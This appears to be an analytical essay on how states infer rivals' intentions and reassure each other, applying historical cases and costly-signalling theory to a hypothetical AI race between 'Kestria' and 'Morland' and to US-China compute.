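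Meetings let leaders question the other side directly and watch how it answers. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains why even a private threat can be informative, though it is easy to make. If Kestria threatens Morland over chip exports, Morland may decide that Kestria is hostile in general and stop cooperating on other matters too. Kestria would not want to run that risk if it cared little about chip exports, so Morland can infer that Kestria probably does care about them.

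This reasoning gives less support for believing reassurances. A promise of peace doesn't put the relationship at risk in the same way, and an aggressor has a strong incentive to make one.

### Three accounts of which evidence observers use

Yarhi-Milo's article is the most detailed study of how governments have used these kinds of evidence. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. By "intentions" she means a state's plans for the existing order, not its motives. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, an opportunistic state would like to extend it but won't sacrifice much to do so, and a status quo state wants only to keep its position.

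She compares three accounts of how observers judge these plans. They make different predictions about, for example, what happens when a rival signs an arms treaty:

| Account | Evidence that observers use | When a treaty should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weak state or joining a binding institution | When the rival signs |
| Military capabilities | Growth or cuts in the rival's forces, compared with their own | When its forces actually shrink |
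| Selective attention | Leaders use what fits their beliefs or makes a vivid impression, and intelligence agencies use what they know how to count | At different times for different observers |

In each case Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when an account predicted they would. She then checked the reasons people gave at the time, in case the timing was a coincidence.

### Britain and Nazi Germany, 1934–39

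Germany's forces grew so fast in these years that this should have been an easy case for the capabilities account. British leaders worried about German rearmament, but they didn't treat it as their main evidence of what Hitler planned. They argued instead about his actions, and disagreed almost every time.

When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, decided that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its commitments. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister the next year, still thought Germany's aims were limited. After Germany absorbed Austria in 1938, Chamberlain said that Hitler could not be planning to seize all of Czechoslovakia, because he wanted to bring only Germans into the Reich.

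Chamberlain met Hitler three times during the crisis of September 1938 over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Some cabinet ministers pointed to promises Hitler had already broken. Lord Halifax, Eden's successor, changed his mind that month. Over the winter, secret reports that Hitler might attack in the West alarmed most of the cabinet, but Chamberlain preferred the optimistic dispatches of his ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson.

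Chamberlain gave up this view only when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The invasion was a costly act, as the behaviour account requires. It also broke Hitler's personal promise to Chamberlain, which Yarhi-Milo thinks helps explain why it affected him so strongly.

Britain's military chiefs, by contrast, always judged German plans by the pace of rearmament and the balance of forces. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. This is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies in general than it may seem, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, which left the chiefs to count military forces.

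### The Carter administration, 1977–80

Carter, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance all began with some hope of cooperating with the Soviet Union, though Brzezinski was the most sceptical. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Brzezinski concluded that the Soviets were expansionist. Vance thought they were only being opportunistic, and Carter agreed, though he was increasingly distrustful of them.

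The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind but not Vance's. Carter said it had altered his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. He took it personally, because he believed he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had reached an understanding in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive. None of the three men cited the Soviet military build-up to explain his assessment, although Brzezinski could have used it to support his case.

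The CIA and the State Department's analysts considered the Soviets opportunistic, and the military agencies considered them expansionist, but both camps relied heavily on Soviet strength to judge Soviet intentions. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was strong and confident expected it to become more aggressive. George Tenet, a later CIA director, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

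### The second Reagan administration, 1985–88

The case of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, only partly supports the behaviour account, even though he made repeated concessions that required large sacrifices. President Ronald Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz began to reconsider his intentions in 1987, and in the spring of 1988 the first withdrawals from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections persuaded them.

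Reagan also gave great weight to things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. They held four summits, and Reagan came to regard him as a friend. Reagan was impressed that Soviet citizens whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger knew about the same concessions but didn't change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. One possible explanation is that he had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had.

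American intelligence agencies described Gorbachev's policy as a ploy to gain time and weaken NATO, and didn't revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Part of the trouble was that analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

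### What follows from the three cases

Yarhi-Milo concludes that selective attention fits all three cases best. The behaviour account describes some leaders fairly well. The capabilities account describes intelligence agencies, but it can't explain why leaders in the same government relied on other indicators. Reviewing the 2014 book that grew out of the article, González Bustelo adds in Global Policy that military doctrine, a fourth possible explanation, couldn't account for the difference either.

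Selective attention has an advantage over the other two explanations because its predictions are the least specific. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that it can't predict when observers will change their minds, only which ones are likely to do so sooner. All three cases also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because other governments' records were too thin.

Her study doesn't show whether leaders or agencies judge better. She deliberately didn't measure accuracy, because that would first require establishing what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. Crediting Vansittart and faulting Chamberlain in hindsight doesn't settle the question either. Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted a face-to-face impression, and most people now think it served Reagan well and failed Chamberlain badly, which suggests the method is unreliable.

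In a 2016 interview with Debenedetti, published as *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo called judging a leader in person "highly biased". Experts may not correct this bias. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said that when he briefed the president, he had to accept that Carter might understand Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met him.

If these patterns carry over to AI, Kestria's agencies will count Morland's chips and treat the total as a guide to Morland's plans, even where peaceful and aggressive states would buy the same number. Kestria's president will meet Morland's president and come home with a strong opinion. A briefing that combined the chip count with the president's opinion might look like agreement between independent sources, even though neither was good evidence of what Morland intends.

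### Whether intentions can be known at all

Rosato thinks that no combination of these methods can make a great power confident about another's intentions, by which he means its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He made the case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and summarised it in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

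He starts from the claim that, even in a democracy, only a handful of people know such plans, and that these people want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed. Trager's argument about threats partly answers this by explaining why private talk can sometimes be informative. It doesn't help much with peaceful plans, which are what a state most wants to confirm.

Rosato then argues that a state's character doesn't reveal its plans. He notes that scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony. He adds, rightly, that even a state that seeks security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. He also denies that shared ideology or democracy makes states peaceful. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other powers that he counts as liberal. The example depends on calling the Kaiser's Germany liberal,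 which many historians would not do.

He thinks a state's behaviour is no better a guide to its intentions. Great powers rarely disarm, because it could leave them exposed. They need a mixture of weapons for many purposes, so they can't buy only defensive ones to show that their intentions are peaceful. International institutions haven't punished powerful members that broke the rules. A state's record is useful only if the same leaders still pursue the same goals in the same circumstances.

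But Rosato's evidence shows only that states seldom receive good signals. A good signal could still be useful, because restraint is most informative when fear makes it rare.

He adds that everybody has a reason to mislead. An aggressor may pose as peaceful to catch others off guard, and a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attack. Because each side knows this, it discounts what it sees.

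From these premises he concludes that great powers can't be confident that their rivals are peaceful, and so must compete. The last step needs more support than he gives it. With the payoffs used earlier, Kestria needs to be 67% confident that Morland will hold back, or 89% if being left behind would be a disaster. Both figures are high but well short of certainty. If Kestria could never be that confident, it would have to be because of the particular evidence and stakes, not just because Morland's intentions are private.

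In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article. Kydd's model of an arms race, in which states learn about each other from what they build, already gives one reason to doubt that intentions are inscrutable. Mark Haas, who also replied, found in his study of the end of the Cold War that most American leaders believed in Gorbachev's reforms only after he proposed major democratic institutions. On that account, a state's domestic character did persuade its rival, but only after it had changed drastically.

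In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato also rejects the idea that several weak clues can add up to reliable evidence. Suppose Kestria has five clues, each 1.5 times as likely if Morland is an aggressor. If the clues are independent, together they raise Kestria's estimate that Morland is an aggressor from 30% to 76%. If all five come from one frightened informant, they count as one clue, like Morland's ten data centre announcements, and raise the estimate only to 39%. Rosato is right to be suspicious of long lists of evidence, but an analyst can often check whether the items share a source.

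Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* tests his theory on five relationships that should be hard for it, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. According to a review by Irfan (2023), Rosato finds that the states remained acutely uncertain of each other's intentions, and that Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped competing with the United States because they lacked resources. This may be compatible with Yarhi-Milo's account of Reagan, since she describes what he came to believe, while Rosato denies that governments had good enough grounds for such beliefs.

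Irfan is impressed by the theory but asks how a state can have an intention when intentions exist in individual minds. In 1978, for example, President Carter, his adviser and his secretary of state wanted different policies towards the Soviet Union, so a perfect spy could have reported three intentions and no settled American one. An AI programme backed by a ministry, an army and several companies may involve even more intentions.

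### Plans that don't exist yet

Rosato considers it an even greater problem that intentions can change. New leaders may take over, as Booth and Wheeler also warn, or the same leaders may change their minds because the balance of power, their alliances or the available technology has changed.

Suppose Kestria is 95% sure that Morland's present leaders are peaceful. Each year there is a 10% chance that others replace them for good, and any replacements have a 70% chance of being peaceful. The chance that Morland has peaceful leaders is then about 93% in one year and 79% in ten years. If Kestria's spies confirmed beyond doubt that the present leaders are peaceful, those figures would rise to 97% and 80%.

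Spying is therefore much more useful in a crisis this year than for deciding whether to let Morland build a lead that might last for decades. For that decision, Kestria would do better to look at Morland's steadier interests and at limits that future Morland governments could not easily escape.

### How hawks and doves read the same concession

Historical cases can't fully separate an observer's bias from his reasons, because every official had a slightly different job and saw slightly different papers. Experiments can give everyone the same information. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) challenges the usual assumption that a costly signal means the same thing to everyone who sees it, arguing that people accept or dismiss information depending on whether it fits their beliefs. In its two survey experiments, members of the American public answered questions about the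 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who became more trusting were mainly those who had needed the least reassurance, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

The same concession can narrow or widen a disagreement about a rival's intentions. Suppose a dove in Kestria's government thinks there is a 20% chance that Morland is an aggressor, and a hawk thinks there is a 60% chance. Morland then opens its largest data centre to inspectors. If both think a security seeker would do this with probability 0.6 and an aggressor with probability 0.2, the dove's estimate falls to 8% and the hawk's to 33%, so the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 25. But if the hawk thinks an aggressor would be just as likely as a security seeker to allow inspections, as a trick, his estimate stays at 60% while the dove's still falls to 8%, and the gap grows to 52 points.

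The hawk in the second case has not broken Bayes' rule, and he may even be right about the trick. But his colleagues should worry that he may have thought of it only after seeing the inspectors go in. The same suspicion applies to Weinberger's response to Gorbachev.

An observer's relationship with a country can also affect how they judge its actions. In a survey experiment on 1,515 American adults about relations between China and Japan, breaking a commitment to peace damaged a country's reputation, especially if it was a rival. Respondents still wanted to cooperate on shared problems.

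Members of the public don't run foreign policy, but Kertzer's comparison of many surveys suggests that elites and the public respond to experimental treatments in very similar ways, which makes the findings more relevant to governments. Still, no survey reproduces months of secret briefings, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) notes that there is little experimental work on reassurance between states.

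### Setting tests in advance and using rival teams

One remedy is to write down, before more news arrives, what would change the assessment. If the hawk had recorded a 20% chance that an aggressor would open its data centre, then once the data centre opened he would have had to lower his estimate of aggressive intent or explain what he had got wrong.

A test also has to give a result early enough to act on. In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on the 1935 Anglo-German naval agreement. That was a clear test, but Germany didn't renounce the agreement until April 1939, about six weeks after it had invaded Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain's belief that Hitler wanted only Germans in the Reich was equally clear, but it was refuted only by the invasion itself, when it was too late to save Czechoslovakia. A good test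 for Morland would be something that an aggressor would probably do early and a security seeker would probably not do at all.

Reagan did better by naming, from 1987 on, acts that would show a change in Soviet intentions, including withdrawal from Afghanistan, the release of certain dissidents and more openness about military policy. Some of these were harder for Gorbachev than others. An aggressor could easily release a few dissidents, so Kestria should decide beforehand how much weight to give each item on such a list.

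Another remedy is to have separate teams argue rival hypotheses. One team would have to explain all the evidence assuming that Morland wants only security, and the other assuming that it is an aggressor. Leaders could then see which facts each team struggled to explain.

Using competing teams of analysts works poorly if both teams use the same kind of evidence. In the 1970s, American intelligence agencies disagreed openly about the Soviet Union and recorded minority views in their joint estimates, but they all based their arguments on Soviet military strength. A rival team chosen for its opinions can also add a second bias instead of correcting the first. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its analysts. The panel's members already held hawkish views, and some of their estimates, such as the number of Backfire bombers the Soviet Union would build, proved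 much too high.

Experimental evidence for such methods is mixed. In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a standard technique in which the analyst checks each piece of evidence against every explanation. The analysts who used it didn't follow all its steps. It did not clearly reduce their bias towards a preferred explanation, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

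Forecasting research is more encouraging. In tournaments that American intelligence began funding in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that brief training in probability and working in teams each made forecasts of world events more accurate. The organisers could check the answers to the tournament questions, usually within about a year. There may never be a checkable answer to whether Morland is an aggressor, but Kestria's analysts could forecast events that bear on it, such as whether Morland will admit inspectors by June, and record whose forecasts come true.

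## Commitments that only a restrained rival would make

If Morland admits inspectors by June, or makes some other promise or concession to show that it means no harm, Kestria's analysts need to ask how much that step would hinder Morland if it were planning to dominate Kestria.

### Promises that anyone would make

Suppose Morland's president announces that Morland will never use AI to threaten another country's independence. If a security seeker would say this with probability 0.95 and an aggressor with probability 0.9, Kestria's estimate that Morland is an aggressor falls from 30% to 29%. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

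A costly signal does better. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that the signal only has to be costly for a dishonest sender. For example, Morland could agree to forfeit a fortune if it ever attacked Kestria, which would cost a peaceful Morland nothing.

Talk that doesn't bind a government still has some uses. Patell and Guest think that years of consistent statements by officials provide a little evidence about a country's priorities, and that diplomats need working relationships before they can negotiate anything stronger. Regular meetings also help a government find out whether its rival believes its assurances. Without these meetings, the government might not learn that its assurances had failed until the rival attacked.

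### Four kinds of cost

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasted tying hands with sinking costs, which means incurring a cost at the outset. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that the two differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. From these differences he identified two more kinds of signal, instalment costs and reducible costs.

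Quek's examples concern threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it would defend the ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they lower a state's losses if it goes to war, which offsets part of the expense. A state ties its hands when it makes a public threat that it would be embarrassed to back down from. Political scientists call that embarrassment an audience cost.

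CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | If the sender keeps its word | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk | Now | It gets nothing back | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
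| Instalment | Later | It pays anyway | Tools that account for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | It can recover some or all of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Kestria would learn little about Morland's motives from most of these examples. An aggressor also wants AI that works, so it has its own reasons to test its models and study how they reach their answers. Accounting for chips looks more useful, because it could expose a secret project, and an aggressor is more likely to have one.

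A burden that Morland takes on can help Kestria as a commitment, which changes what Morland will find worth doing, or as a signal, which reveals what Morland already wants. A good commitment could therefore make Kestria safer even if Kestria learns nothing from it about Morland's motives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up the confusion between commitment and signalling.

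Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds. He asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and varied the cost of the threat from 0 to 10. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely):

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
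| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover that cost. The small decreases in the other rows could be due to chance, and even a high instalment cost did not make the threat clearly more believable than no cost. If people judge reassurance the same way, a token sacrifice would do little to convince them. But these participants were judging threats, and reassurance has its own problems.

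### When a decisive advantage is in prospect

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could show restraint, meaning that it would not threaten a rival's survival even if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They analyse the problem as a game between a state that is about to gain such an advantage and a rival that fears it. With Morland as the state in the lead, the game runs like this:

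1. Morland is either restrained or aggressive, and only Morland knows which. It chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. Kestria sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would stop Morland before it gained the advantage.
3. If Kestria doesn't attack, Morland gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 5 in a preventive war, and peace without exploitation is worth 0 to both. Exploiting the advantage would be worth 15 to an aggressive Morland and nothing extra to a restrained one. Kestria would lose 50 if Morland dominated it, so it would rather fight than let a known aggressor dominate it.

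Being left in peace is then worth 5 to a restrained Morland, which avoids a loss of 5. It is worth 20 to an aggressive Morland, which avoids the same loss and later gains 15.

Suppose Morland tries to prove its goodwill by spending money it can't get back. A restrained Morland would spend up to 5 and an aggressive one up to 20, so the aggressive one would match any sum the restrained one would pay. Spending 10 would even suggest aggression, because only an aggressor would think it worthwhile. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since Morland would owe them whether or not it exploited its advantage.

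A penalty that Morland incurs only if it exploits the advantage works differently. With a penalty of 12, an aggressor would still gain 3 by exploiting, so it would do so. With a penalty of 16, it would lose 1, so it would leave Kestria alone. Patell and Guest prove in their appendices that no sunk cost can separate the two types of state, and that a penalty keeps both types peaceful only if it is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, which is 15 here.

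The penalty makes Kestria safe but doesn't reveal Morland's motives. A restrained Morland accepts the penalty because it never expects to incur it, and an aggressive Morland accepts it because the alternative is war. Kestria should therefore still put the chance that Morland is an aggressor at 30%.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressor might hate to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects Kestria to catch up. If an aggressive Morland would lose 8 by leaving it unused, accepting a penalty of 21 would give it −6 if it exploited the advantage and −8 if it didn't. Both are worse than the −5 it would get from war, so it would refuse the penalty, and only a restrained Morland would accept.

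Refusals of this sort may not be rare. According to Yoder, the greediest states in models of reassurance consistently reveal their aims because they would rather pursue them at once than wait. But the prospect of a decisive advantage is a much better reason to wait than most aggressors have had.

Kestria can also learn more from a commitment it didn't force on Morland. Suppose Morland knows that Kestria won't attack, whatever Morland does. A restrained Morland would still lose nothing by accepting a penalty of 16, while an aggressive one would give up a gain of 15 and get nothing in return, so acceptance would be strong evidence of restraint. Kestria's threat of war may therefore secure the commitment but make it much less informative.

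### Finding a penalty that is large enough

Political leaders usually commit themselves by making a public promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this would work for a state with a decisive advantage. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their own country gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a state that dominated everyone might no longer care how they treated it. Its leaders might still prefer being admired to ruling as tyrants, which Patell and Guest consider a real reason to keep a promise, but probably not a strong enough one.

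They call this difficulty the power-shift problem. The penalty has to outweigh temptations that Morland will face only after it has become far more powerful. If Morland has an economy of $2 trillion and stakes $100 billion on its good behaviour, it risks 5% of a year's output. If AI then makes the economy ten times larger, the same stake is only 0.5% of a year's output.

Yoder sees a similar obstacle for any rising power that offers reassurance, since an aggressor may cooperate until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Threats don't have this problem, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will probably be more willing when it is stronger.

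Reducible costs don't depend on voters getting angry. Morland could put valuable assets in escrow with an independent party and forfeit them if it broke its word. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, Morland could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that Morland keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. They also mention prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful.

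Escrow has weaknesses. Nobody knows what sum would be enough, and a government would probably reject any sum that large. A dominant Morland might also seize the chips by force. However, it would have to attack Kestria and the chips' host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on Kestria.

### Leaders who change

The type-shift problem is a sharper form of Rosato's worry that intentions change. A restrained Morland may not stay restrained once dominance is within reach, and Kestria's fear of this can be enough to start a war.

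In the example, Kestria loses 5 from war and 50 from domination, so it will tolerate at most a 10% chance of domination. Even if Morland is certainly restrained today, Kestria should attack if Morland has a 15% chance of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage and nothing would then stop it from dominating Kestria.

Patell and Guest say that this can undo an agreement based on penalties too. That claim seems too strong given their assumptions, because a penalty of 16 would deter any leaders who valued domination at 15, whenever they came to power. It would fail if the new leaders valued domination at 25 or found a way to avoid the penalty. So the penalty has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious government Morland is likely to have, which makes the political problem worse.

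### Removing the option to dominate

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for a state to dominate others even if it wanted to. Morland might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon, or AI that has them but refuses to use them, even when Morland's own generals ask. If Kestria could be sure of either, it would no longer need to know Morland's motives.

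Kestria would find it very hard to be sure that Morland was keeping such a commitment. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse harmful requests, and anyone who holds a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Kestria would have to check the systems it knew about and also confirm that Morland had no secret ones. Even if the AI never worked on weapons, ordinary research could produce dangerous technology. A safe system might also help build an unsafe successor.

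One proposed solution is for each system to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because engineers may need to change an AI system's goals to fix a mistake, and a government could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

The guarantee could instead apply to weapons. An "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would need to make up a large part of Morland's arsenal, and neither side could have a way to trick them. Morland might fake an attack on itself to unlock its shields, and Kestria might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon that switches itself off inside Kestria's borders would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

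Morland could also set up an automatic punishment for its own aggression, such as a switch that would cut power to its military data centres if sensors detected a Morlandian first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if a party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

False alarms would be a serious danger with any of these machines. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts may forgive a human error in a crisis more readily than one by an AI-directed system. If a Morlandian shield fired by mistake, Kestria might retaliate partly to punish Morland for trusting a machine with the decision.

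### Smaller steps and realistic doubts

Some measures need no new technology. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave. It could appoint officials who have a record of caring about sovereignty. It could also stop exempting secret programmes for AI-derived weapons from normal reporting to Congress, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

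The wording of such rules would matter. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. Covert action is another gap, because existing law sometimes lets a president keep most of Congress uninformed for a long time.

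New rules can also alarm the people they are meant to reassure. If the United States suddenly restricted AI-derived weapons, its rivals might conclude that it expected to have some soon.

Patell and Guest don't think any of these steps would be enough alone. They are more hopeful about several together, mainly because a real rival would be unsure about much that the game assumes. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state will get one, or that the leading state would use one to destroy the rival's independence.

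If Kestria is certain that Morland will gain a decisive advantage, and thinks there is a 30% chance that Morland would exploit it, Kestria faces a 30% chance of domination. To prevent a war, Morland has to bring that down to 10%, which takes evidence about 3.9 times as likely from a restrained state as from an aggressor. If Kestria instead thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that Morland would gain it if it is, the chance of domination starts at about 15%. To bring that down to 10%, Morland only has to lower Kestria's estimate of the chance that Morland is an aggressor from 30% to about 20%, which takes evidence about 1.7 times as likely from a restrained state.

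A few modest measures might provide the weaker evidence, but they are unlikely to provide the stronger. Kestria might also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case Morland's restraint would only have to last until then.

If Morland's companies and officials boast that their AI will soon give them complete dominance, the country's assurances will have to meet a higher standard of proof.

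### Reassurance that exposes the state offering it

So far Morland has been the stronger state, and its signals have cost it money or limited its freedom of action. A state without a commanding lead may also put itself in danger by reassuring a rival. If Morland pauses its largest training run for a year to show goodwill, and Kestria turns out to be an aggressor, Kestria may use the year to get ahead.

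Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a security seeker usually has to do something an aggressor would not do to show its motives, and that this will often leave it more vulnerable to attack.

Montgomery also disputes the common view that reassurance is easiest in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and defending is easier than attacking. All states in that world, including aggressors, have reason to buy defences, so buying them doesn't reveal a state's motives. A state would have to make very large concessions to show that it wasn't an aggressor. In his view, a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if the two kinds of weapon can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

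If he is right, few states are likely to meet these conditions with AI, since offensive AI is so hard to tell from defensive AI. He also gives Kestria a reason not to read too much into the lack of a grand gesture from Morland, which may be afraid of what would follow one.

Yoder adds that this fear makes aggressors harder to identify. If frightened security seekers rarely make risky concessions, an aggressor that makes none looks like them. By contrast, a state that is willing to fight can often show it without sacrificing much.

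It can also be unclear how much a concession reveals about areas it doesn't cover. If Morland opened its medical AI laboratories to Kestrian scientists but kept its cyber command closed, its leaders would want Kestria to see the laboratories as typical of Morland's AI work. Kestria should give the gesture weight only if it thinks the laboratories are evidence about the activities it fears most.

In a 2000 article and a 2005 book, Kydd proposes reducing the danger of exposure by proceeding in steps. The first step should be small enough for a security seeker to survive if the other side betrays it, but large enough that an aggressor would rather not match it. If the rival matches it, each side has reason to trust the other a little more and to risk a larger step.

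Suppose Morland thinks there is a 70% chance that Kestria wants only security. A full agreement to limit AI would be worth 40 to Morland if Kestria kept it and −100 if Kestria cheated. Signing at once is then worth −2 on average, so Morland should refuse.

Morland could first try a tenth of the agreement, with 4 to gain and 10 to lose. A peaceful Kestria would certainly match this step, and an aggressive one would match it with probability 0.3. If Kestria matches it, Morland's confidence that Kestria is peaceful rises from 70% to 89%, and the rest of the agreement becomes worth the risk. Morland can expect to gain about 18 over both steps.

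The method depends on the aggressor's impatience. If an aggressive Kestria expected the last step to give it a decisive advantage, it would match every earlier step. Morland's confidence would then stay at 70%, and the remaining nine-tenths of the agreement would still not be worth the risk. This is the sunk-cost problem again. Small steps can build trust between states that could survive a betrayal, but they do much less when the last step could give one side a decisive advantage.

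### The Soviet concessions of 1987–88

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions are probably the best-known attempt by a great power to reassure its rivals, and Montgomery uses Gorbachev's arms policies as a case study. In December 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty to abolish their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. That December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

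The missile treaty was a costly signal, but perhaps one that an aggressor would have given up little to send. The Soviet Union gave up about 1,000 more missiles than the United States, yet it kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could reach Western Europe. The cuts Gorbachev promised in December 1988 affected the forces an invasion would need. Besides the tanks, he promised to withdraw troops trained to land and cross rivers under fire.

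A sceptic in Washington might have started out 60% confident that the Soviet Union was an aggressor. Suppose the sceptic thought a security seeker would sign the missile treaty with probability 0.7 and an aggressor with probability 0.5, and would make the December cuts with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The treaty would have lowered the sceptic's estimate to 52%, and the cuts would then have lowered it to 21%. In fact, American officials disagreed for years about what the concessions meant.

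Some of that disagreement was reasonable. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and a government that can't afford its army may shrink it whatever its aims are. If an aggressor in that position would have made the December cuts with probability 0.3, the sceptic should have ended at 45%.

The sequence fits Kydd's advice fairly well, since the concessions became larger and harder to dismiss as tricks. The Soviet Union could also bear the risk that worries Montgomery, because it still had its nuclear deterrent and, even after the cuts, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would have more tanks in Europe than NATO.

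A state that leads in AI would find it harder than Gorbachev did to reassure its rivals. The Soviet Union was declining, so its rivals had less reason to fear that it was waiting until it could dominate them. Its concessions were also slow to reverse, because a government needs years to rebuild a tank division. An AI leader's power would be growing, and it could restart a paused training run the next day.

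## The United States and China

One can stipulate how a peaceful state would behave in the case of Kestria and Morland, but not in the case of the United States and China. An observer can still hold both countries to the same standard by asking what each is building, what its government says it wants, what they would quarrel over without AI, and what each has been willing to give up.

### What each side is building

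The United States has far more computing power than China. In a 2025 study for the research group Epoch AI, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that the United States had 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. The sample covered only part of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs.

Spending plans for 2026 show a similar gap. In January, Meta forecast capital spending of $115–135 billion for the year. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), according to the Financial Times. Both companies make most of their money from social media, but Meta planned to spend five to six times as much.

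China's smaller build-up is poor evidence of restraint, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. The best Nvidia chip they can get with a licence is the H200, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes as second-tier. Chinese firms can also rent chips in data centres abroad, so counting only data centres in China would miss some of their computing power.

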